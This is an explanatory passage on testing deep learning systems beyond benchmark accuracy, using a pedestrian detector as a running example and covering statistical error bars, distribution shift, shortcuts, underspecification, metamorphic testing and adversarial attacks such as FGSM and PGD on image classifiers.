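# Testing deep learning systems beyond benchmark accuracy: robustness, interpretability and industrial practice

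## What does benchmark accuracy measure, and what does assurance require?

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a program that finds pedestrians in camera images, an engineer collects images, pays people to label them, and fits a neural network to the labelled images instead of writing rules about legs or coats. A neural network consists of connected layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. Developers usually judge the finished network by its benchmark accuracy, the share of examples in a fixed, labelled test set that it answers correctly. Benchmark accuracy does not show how the network behaves on changed inputs, why it produces its outputs, or how much of the network those outputs depend on.

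The example throughout is a pedestrian detector for a car. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume it takes one image from the front camera and outputs either "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Real detectors also draw a box around each person, which makes them more complicated to score.

### Training and scoring

Training starts from random weights. An algorithm runs a batch of labelled images through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels. It then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch. After many thousands of rounds the network may fit its training images perfectly, but that alone is weak evidence that it can classify new ones. *Generalization in Classification*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that a program could memorise every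 training image and its label and still have to guess at any new image.

Developers hold some labelled images back and score the network only on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace its adoption as standard practice to the US defence research agency DARPA, which had funded researchers who made grand promises about machine vision and translation and wanted a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted shared tasks with public training data and hidden test data. Today's public leaderboards descend from that arrangement.

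What the developer wants to know is the expected error, meaning the average error over every image the detector could meet. What the developer has is the average error on the test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the second is a fair estimate of the first:

- The test data are independent of the model, so nobody trained on them.
- The test examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
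- There are enough of them.

Textbooks usually state the second condition for training and test data together, requiring that both be drawn independently from identical distributions. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* calls this the IID assumption. A developer can easily meet it by shuffling one set of images and splitting it in two. But the test score applies on the road only if the images the system receives there also come from that distribution, with the same mix of streets, weather and cameras, and shuffling can't ensure that.

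### How precise is a score of 95%?

Suppose the detector classifies 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly. Each image is a trial with two outcomes, so the standard error of the score is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of images. This gives √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.0022. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, about 0.43 percentage points, so the detector's accuracy on images of this kind is plausibly between 94.6% and 95.4%.

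Halving the interval takes four times as many images. The interval is widest for a model that is right about half the time. For that worst case, Dive into Deep Learning calculates that ±1 point requires 10,000 examples, or roughly 15,000 under a more conservative formula that holds exactly for finite samples.

Small leads on a leaderboard often fall inside these margins. Suppose a rival detector scores 95.4%, and the two teams used separate test sets of 10,000 images each. The margin on the difference is about ±0.6 points, so the lead of 0.4 points could easily be noise. Scoring both detectors on the same images narrows the margin, since they tend to fail on the same hard ones. If their image-by-image results have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives a margin of about ±0.42 points, which is still slightly larger than the lead.

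These calculations assume that the images are independent, but often they aren't. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Consecutive frames from one drive are similarly related. If a similar factor applied to the detector, ±0.43 would become ±1.3.

Whether the 95% needs an interval depends on which kind of accuracy it describes. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. If only these 10,000 images matter, and the network always gives the same output for the same image, then 95% is exact and needs no margin. The ±0.43 applies to generalized accuracy. Most people who quote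 a benchmark score mean something like generalized accuracy, though they seldom say so.

Repeated use of a test set also weakens the estimate. If a team scores 20 detectors, each with an independent 5% chance of a misleading result, the chance that at least one misleads is about 64%, and the team will be tempted to pick that one. In practice the damage seems smaller than the theory allows. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the Kaggle platform, where entrants had repeatedly checked their progress against one test set, and compared those rankings with the results on a second set used only once. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. A separate problem is that models may have seen published test questions during training. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that scores models on data their developers cannot access, as PYMNTS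 reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Even a precise accuracy score does not show which kinds of error a detector makes. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 test images contain a pedestrian. One detector misses 400 of them and raises 100 false alarms, while another misses 10 and raises 490 false alarms. Both score 95%, but the first misses 40% of the pedestrians and the second misses 1%. Safety requirements therefore normally set a separate limit for each kind of error, as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests for cancer screening.

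### Showing that failures are rare

For a safety function, the interesting case is a set of tests with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this exact bound for small medical trials. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to the statistician Hanley, who in 1983 warned against treating a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

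Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore support a claim of fewer than about 3 failures in 10,000. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. A single failure would raise the bound to roughly 1.6 in a million, and the tester would have to start again with a longer run.

The requirement is stricter than it looks, because a detector whose true failure rate is exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true failure rate must be about one in 28 million.

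A camera at 30 frames per second records three million frames in about 28 hours, but the rule applies to independent tests. A pedestrian who stays in view for four seconds supplies 120 nearly identical frames, so the number of independent tests is closer to the number of separate encounters.

Engineers met this obstacle long before deep learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take, on average, about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that only fairly modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

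Both the ±0.43 and the 3/n hold only if the tests are independent, the probability of failure stays constant, the test conditions match the conditions of use, and someone can tell a failure from a success. Butler and Finelli note that the task becomes even harder if the failure probability changes over time, because the tester must then estimate a whole curve instead of one number. For example, the failure probability of a vehicle's detector can change with the seasons between July and November.

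### Specifications, branches and the test oracle

Aviation software is nonetheless used in flight, partly because testers of ordinary software can draw on more than statistics. For example, a program might be required to brake if an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. This rule is a specification, so it determines whether each output is right or wrong. The code has two branches, and a tester can read them, choose an input for each and add one at the boundary. Measuring code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests execute, then reveals which parts they missed.

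A trained network offers neither aid in a usable form. Its code consists mostly of loops of multiplication and addition that run in full for every image, so a single photograph can bring code coverage close to 100%. What distinguishes a pedestrian from a lamp post is in the weights, which have no branches to read. (Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates, is an attempt at a substitute.)

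Hawkins and colleagues specify a pedestrian detector, starting from the requirement that at 50 metres from a crossing the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. They turn this into the condition that no box in the output may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. This condition is exact and testable, but it still contains the word "pedestrian", which nobody has defined in terms of pixels.

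In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. They observe that where no specification or automatic check will do, the last resort is a human being. Benchmark accuracy relies on people labelling the test images in advance, and companies usually hire outside firms for this, according to *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021). The labels cover only those images, so a new image from the road has no oracle until somebody looks at it. Where the labellers made errors, the score measures agreement with those errors.

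*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) attributes the oracle problem to the random element in learned systems, whose outputs for the same input can change over time. This explanation applies to systems that keep learning in use. A detector with frozen weights normally gives the same output for the same image, but the oracle problem remains because testers still lack a statement of what the output should be. One workaround, which the paper traces to Weyuker in 1982, is to run several systems built for the same task and examine the inputs on which they disagree. Any disagreement means at least one system is wrong, but the comparison can miss mistakes that all the systems share.

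A single wrong output means a bug in ordinary software, but not necessarily in a learned system. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) explains that this is because developers validate learned systems on averages. A target of 95% accuracy on 10,000 images permits errors on any 500 of them.

In black-box testing, testers supply inputs and check outputs without looking inside the system. A benchmark score is a black-box result. White-box testing also uses internal values, which for a neural network are its weights, the activations of its neurons, and the gradients that show how an output responds to small changes. A tester with access to all these values may still be unable to explain what the network does, such as why a detector missed a cyclist in a grey coat.

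### The properties that accuracy leaves out

Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not change the answer. A robustness test of a pedestrian detector, for example, would check whether it still detects a pedestrian in drizzle or in a mirrored image. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) gives the example of a publicly distributed image classifier that labelled a photograph of a white shark correctly but labelled the same photograph, flipped left to right, as a washbasin. Accuracy on the original photographs could not have revealed this error because the test set contained no flipped copies.

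Interpretability concerns the reasons for an output. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a pedestrian braking system for *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They use the word for how much sense a model makes to a human observer, in their case the assessor who reviews the safety argument. One common tool is attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output. For the pedestrian detector, the features are pixels, and the scores form a map laid over the image. If the high scores fall on the white stripes of a crossing instead of the person, the detector may have learned to find crossings. Such a detector would still have excellent accuracy on a test set where nearly every pedestrian stands on a crossing.

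Redundancy here means the part of a network that can be removed with little change in its behaviour. Engineers find it by pruning, which means deleting weights or neurons from the trained network and measuring how its behaviour changes. If deleting half of the detector's weights barely changes its outputs on the test images, those weights contribute little there, but they may still matter for images the test set lacks, such as those of people in wheelchairs. Pruning therefore shows how much of the network the measured behaviour depends on, which can differ greatly between two detectors with identical scores. Safety engineers also use "redundancy" to mean a second component, such as a radar, that can take over when the first one fails.

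Assurance is justified confidence, backed by an argument and evidence, that a system has a required property in its intended use. An accuracy score can be part of the evidence, but the argument also has to establish what the detector must do, under which conditions, and why the tests are relevant to those conditions. A safety case is the structured form of such an argument. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that the safety requirements in Hawkins and colleagues' method always rest on the model's performance and robustness. Redundancy, as the term is used in pruning, is neither of these, so anyone who offers pruning results as evidence of safety has to show how the two are connected.

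The accuracy a detector needs depends on the rest of the car. Hawkins and colleagues note that the requirements on a learned component can be lower when a component without machine learning backs it up. The same 95%-accurate detector might therefore be acceptable in a car whose radar can trigger the brakes independently, but not in one that relies on the camera alone.

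## Why do models with high accuracy fail in use?

A model that scores 95% on a sound test set can still fail in use because of distribution shift, shortcuts, poor accuracy on some subgroups or underspecification. A single failure often involves more than one of these. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used older image classifiers, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current models. However, studies from 2024 to 2026 still find the same problems.

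### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers train and test a model on and the data it receives in use. A pedestrian detector built on summer images from Munich faces a large shift in Oslo in January. Much smaller shifts also matter, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues found in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that was for years the main benchmark for image classifiers. To make the new images as similar to the old ones as possible, they took candidates from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the photographs that showed each category. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, ten per category.

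Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about ±1 point.

The ranking of the models hardly changed between the old test set and the new one, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against overfitting as the cause of the drop in accuracy. Researchers had tuned their models against the old test set for nearly a decade, so overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, because they had the most tuning behind them. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, which would not have changed the ranking.

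They put most of the drop down to how the workers' choices determined the test set. For each photograph they recorded the share of workers who had selected it as an example of its category, and they built three test sets from the same pool by different rules:

| Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
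| 93% | +2.1 points |

The team removed incorrect images from all three sets by hand, so the accuracy difference of about 14 points came from a detail of the labelling procedure and not from a change in the task. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones, so the new images seem harder mainly for the models.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduces ImageNet-C, which creates shifts deliberately by applying 15 corruptions, such as blur, snow, fog and pixelation, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. A network's score on one corruption is the sum of its error rates at the five levels divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. The average of these scores over the 15 corruptions is the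 mean corruption error, which is 100% for AlexNet by definition.

ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scored 76.7%. Its error rate on clean images was 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet, so errors had fallen by 45% on clean images but by only about 23% on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much each network's error rate on corrupted images rose above its clean error rate, and on that measure found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

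Shift can also occur inside one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They measured its AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.76 on patients from the collection used to build it, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution, which ran until January 2022.

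### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the test data but has no real connection with the task. When developers split one pool of images at random, the shortcut ends up in both the training and test sets, so a model that relies on it gets a higher test score. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists known examples, including image textures, photo backgrounds and rare words in text.

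Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a medical case with 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. The team trained a network on pooled images from Mount Sinai and NIH, then tested it on new patients:

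| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The pooled score is higher than the score at either hospital alone because it includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. In the pooled data, 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the images without it came from NIH, so a network can rank most pairs of patients correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

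A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right on more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it.

To check whether the network exploited the difference between hospitals, the team drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each sample had 5% pneumonia overall, and only the split between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had a 5% pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on internal test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the shortcut caused the gap, since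 strengthening it raised the internal score and lowered the external one. The size of the external loss is less certain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

Testing at another hospital catches this kind of shortcut, but not one that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network may learn to find the tube because it is easier to see than the collapse. It could then do well on X-rays from any hospital and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who still need a diagnosis. Similarly, a detector that looks for crossings instead of pedestrians could pass a test in any city with striped crossings.

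### Subgroups behind an average

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 test images show night scenes. Detector A makes mistakes at the same rate day and night, while detector B makes none by day but gets half of the night images wrong.

| | Errors on 9,000 day images | Errors on 1,000 night images | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 450 | 50 | 95% |
| Detector B | 0 | 500 | 95% |

At night, A is right 95% of the time and B is right 50% of the time. The overall score also depends on how common night images are. If q is the share of night images, B's accuracy is 1 − q/2. In a northern winter, when perhaps half of all driving happens in the dark, A stays at 95% but B drops to 75%, even though both networks are as accurate as before on each kind of image.

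A shortcut works for most examples and fails for the exceptions, so models that rely on shortcuts often perform poorly on some subgroups. Waterbirds, a standard test of this, places photographs of birds on new backgrounds, with most water birds over water and most land birds over land. A network that classifies the background gets most of the images right but fails on birds in unusual places. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports 57.3% accuracy on the worst group after ordinary training.

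A network fits the exceptions one by one, so its predictions for them are fragile. Kumar uses this fragility to find the exceptions without group labels. After training, Kumar applies a fixed perturbation to each training image and notes which predictions flip. The images whose predictions flip are mostly the exceptions. Rebalancing the training data in their favour raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the developer knows the true groups.

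Accuracy on a group is harder to measure when the group is small. The 95% margin around B's score of 50% is about ±3 points with 1,000 night images, but it would be about ±22 points with 20. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an extreme case, a minority group with only two examples in the data used to choose between models. A developer who tries many training settings may select a model that got both examples right by luck. Across the study's experiments, the group-based scores used for selection clearly overestimated performance on the final test.

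### Underspecification

Two detectors trained on the same data with the same code can also behave differently in use. A network has so many weights that many different settings fit the training images about equally well. The setting the developer gets depends on random choices, such as the starting weights. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equivalent test scores. These models may still behave differently on other data.

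Underspecification differs from faults that the training data cause in every model. For example, a skin cancer classifier relied on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous. Any model that fits such data as well as possible will use the ink, so retraining would reproduce the fault. With underspecification, retraining may produce a different fault or none.

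To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They repeated the last stage of training 30 times in the same way for BiT, a larger network pretrained on many more images. They then tested all the copies on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

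| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on clean images, but their accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated images. Sampling error with 50,000 test images would account for only about 0.2 points, so the networks really do differ. Clean accuracy did not help predict which copies would do best on corrupted images, as the confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero. BiT did far better on average, which suggests that scale helps a great deal, but its copies still varied noticeably in accuracy when the contrast was changed.

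The medical results are less decisive. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin condition model varied in accuracy within several skin types, but for most of these the variation could have been noise. It looked systematic for one type (p = 0.03), though D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

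A night test of one copy of the pedestrian detector therefore does not show how another copy will perform at night. If the manufacturer retrains the network with a few new images, it has to repeat the test, even if the overall accuracy is still 95%. But when many copies are equally accurate overall, the manufacturer can pick the one that does best at night and lose almost nothing elsewhere.

### Accuracy on the line

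Benchmark accuracy still has some value as a guide to performance in use. The best evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks, and scored them on ordinary test data and on shifted data. When they plotted one score against the other, the models often fell almost exactly on a line. R², the share of the variation in shifted scores that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for the move from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, 0.990 for fog added to CIFAR-10, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. More training data of the same kind, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line but not away from it.

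The plots use a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the points then form a line. Imagine the two classes as clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and pushes them in a random direction. In a space with enough dimensions, a random push almost never lines up with the direction that a given classifier relies on, so it has little effect. What remains is

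probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(ordinary accuracy).

If α/γ is 0.7, for example, a model with 95% ordinary accuracy falls to 87.5% and one with 97% falls to 90.6%, so the second model is still more accurate.

This is a strong argument for continuing to improve ordinary accuracy. However, the line preserves only the models' ranking, and their scores can still fall. Models lost 11 points or more on ImageNetV2, even though it has one of the best fits. A developer also needs labelled images from the new conditions to locate the line, and could use those same images to test the detector directly.

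The line is also compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' results, because Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, whereas the 50 copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same clean accuracy. Clean accuracy can reliably separate a 60% model from an 80% model without helping a developer choose between two models at 75.9%, which is closer to the choice developers face just before release.

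The theory assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the model has learned. An attacker who designs adversarial examples deliberately violates this assumption. The assumption also fails when a shortcut disappears at another hospital, because the shift removes the feature the model relies on.

Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for tumour detection, models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at a new one. For CIFAR-10 images with independent random noise added to each pixel, R² was only 0.44. As the theory predicts, it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

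Later work found that this relation can reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed cases on several datasets where models with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy under shift. Developers who choose models by ordinary accuracy will then pass over those that are most accurate under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled data combined with features irrelevant to the task can cause such a reversal.

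Researchers also disagree about what can be concluded from the line where it holds. Many took it as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most of the benchmarks contain no shift that would make a shortcut harmful, so models that depend on shortcuts still score well on them.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, raised a different objection, that the line can result from averaging. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several collections and tested them on 71,433 images from another hospital system. Across all the images, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was +0.86. They then used an optimisation algorithm to search for the subset with the lowest correlation. On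 a subset of 55,000 images, or 77%, the correlation was −0.60, so the other 23% must account for the positive trend.

A search for negative correlations will tend to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The negative correlation became weaker, but did not disappear, when the two groups contained different types of network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the effect. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation ranged from 6% to 75% of the images across the seven test sets they studied.

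Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, has since put these figures more strongly. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes her as saying that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6 to 75% of new data. But those percentages are based on a correlation threshold of −0.3, which means only that models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do somewhat worse on the subset. It doesn't show that the best model became the worst, or how many points it lost. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the positive correlation is often an artefact of averaging, but in the published abstract they wrote only that it can be one.

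The affected patients are also hard to identify. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with enlargement of the central chest or conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. But one category of pleural findings made up 68% of the selected subset and 61% of the full set, a difference too small for a hospital to use as a warning sign for individual patients.

The reversal did not appear in vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The team used these models without further training on the tasks, and their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The team had not trained these models on data from the source of either the ordinary or the shifted images, so the comparison differs from the one for the other networks. The models' earlier training data may also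 have included both sets, since many of these datasets are public.

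## How is robustness tested, and what does a robustness score establish?

Some robustness tests apply a fixed list of realistic corruptions, such as the blur and snow in ImageNet-C. Metamorphic tests change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer. Adversarial attacks search for the most damaging small change to each image, while formal certification tries to prove that no such change exists. The same network can score 86% under one attack and 46% under another, so a robustness score means little unless the tester also states which changes were allowed and how the tester searched for damaging ones.

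### Metamorphic tests

A corruption suite reuses the labels of the original test images, because corruptions such as fog do not change which objects are in the image. Metamorphic testing also works on unlabelled images. The tester defines a metamorphic relation, a rule that links a change in the input to the expected change in the output, and checks whether the model's outputs satisfy it. Ahuja and colleagues give examples for a system that draws boxes around objects. If the tester mirrors the image, the labels should stay the same and the boxes move to the mirrored positions. If the tester adds an object without covering any others, the system should count more objects than before.

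Metamorphic testing partly solves the oracle problem. When the outputs for the original and transformed inputs break the expected rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the tester doesn't know which. A model that misses the same pedestrian in both the original and the mirrored image passes the test.

Ahuja and colleagues tested several relations on a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Its accuracy was 99.26% on the original digits, 96.23% when they were rotated by 30°, 74.99% at 60° and 57.04% at 90°. A network trained on digits with the 60° rotation scored 98.8% on rotated digits and 99.06% on the originals, so the added training largely fixed this weakness with little loss of accuracy on the originals.

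The tester also has to check that the relation is true. With shifts of half the image size, accuracy fell to 17%, and training on shifted digits raised it only to 86.82%. Shifts that large can push much of a digit out of the picture, so a person might make some of the same errors.

### Combinations of changes

A detector on the road may face dusk, drizzle and a smeared lens at once. It can pass a test for each and still fail when they occur together, but as more conditions are considered, there are soon too many combinations to test them all. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tests one or two changes at a time and predicts the results for combinations of three or more.

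The user chooses the kinds of change to apply to the test images and their severity levels. Three kinds with levels from 0 (no change) to 5 give 6³ = 216 combinations: the unchanged images, 15 single changes, 75 pairs and 125 triples. The score for each combination is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly. If the changes acted independently, the tester could multiply the scores for single changes to get the score for a combination. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for three single changes would imply 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for all three together.

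But changes often interact, so TestifAI trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the outcomes of the 91 simpler tests. The forest predicts the scores for the 125 triples. To save further computation, TestifAI feeds images through the model in batches of 100 and ends a test once the score has settled.

To check the predictions, Arif and colleagues ran all 216 combinations on five tasks: handwritten digits, small photographs, objects in driving scenes, German traffic signs and pairs of questions. They report an error below 7% for aggregate scores and 60 to 80% fewer model runs. The saving ranged from 58% for the questions to 83% for the traffic signs. Skipping 125 of the 216 combinations saves 58%, and stopping early accounts for the rest. The method should save more with more kinds of change, because with four kinds the unchanged images, single changes and pairs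 make up only 171 of 1,296 combinations.

The 7% figure somewhat understates the prediction error, since many of the aggregate scores include tests that TestifAI actually ran. When all three changes had a severity of at least 3, every score was a prediction, and the error reached 10.9 percentage points on the worst task. A predicted accuracy of 85% in heavy weather could therefore mean a true accuracy of 74%. The predictions are good enough to show a team where to test next, but too imprecise for a safety requirement. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the method can go wrong when three changes interact in a way that testing them in pairs doesn't reveal, and they suggest also testing a few combinations of three.

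Severe combinations can also produce images that nobody could recognise. TestifAI can predict a measure of image quality and leave out the worst combinations. But Arif and colleagues found recognisable and unrecognisable images with the same quality score, so someone who knows the application still has to choose the cutoff.

### How adversarial attacks work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. Researchers usually limit the largest change to any single pixel value, called the ℓ∞ distance, and write the limit as ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a common choice is ε = 8/255, or about 0.03. Another measure, the ℓ2 distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so limiting it still allows a larger change to a few pixels.

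Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with a linear model why such small changes can matter. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. The weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, and one image of a pedestrian scores +0.8. An attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. The score falls by

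10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1,

from +0.8 to −0.2, and the detector no longer reports the pedestrian. No pixel has moved by more than about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps.

Adding random noise to test images is a poor substitute for an attack. Noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the increases and decreases from individual pixels nearly cancel. If every weight has a magnitude of exactly 0.01 and each of the 10,000 pixels moves by 0.01 in a random direction, the standard deviation of the change in score is 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01. Flipping the answer would take a change of 80 standard deviations.

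In a neural network the effect of a pixel depends on the other pixels, so the attacker has no fixed list of weights to read. The gradient of the loss takes their place. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

- x is the original image, y its correct label and x′ the altered image.
- θ stands for the network's weights, which the attack leaves alone.
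- J is the loss, the same measure of error that training tries to lower.
- ∇ₓ J is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly.
- sign replaces each of those numbers with +1, −1 or 0, so that only the direction counts.
- ε is the size of the change to each pixel.

FGSM takes one step, which is the best possible attack within the perturbation limit if the loss is linear over that distance. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many linear pieces of the network, which contradicts the near-linearity their explanation assumes. The linear example is therefore only a rough guide to deep networks.

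Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes better with a curved loss by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. The projection Π brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit, and the attacker can repeat it from several starting points.

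Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also used PGD as a defence. In their adversarial training, PGD finds a damaging change to each training image, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. They attacked one such network, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, in several ways with ε = 8/255:

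| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, calculated on a normally trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, calculated on a separate adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
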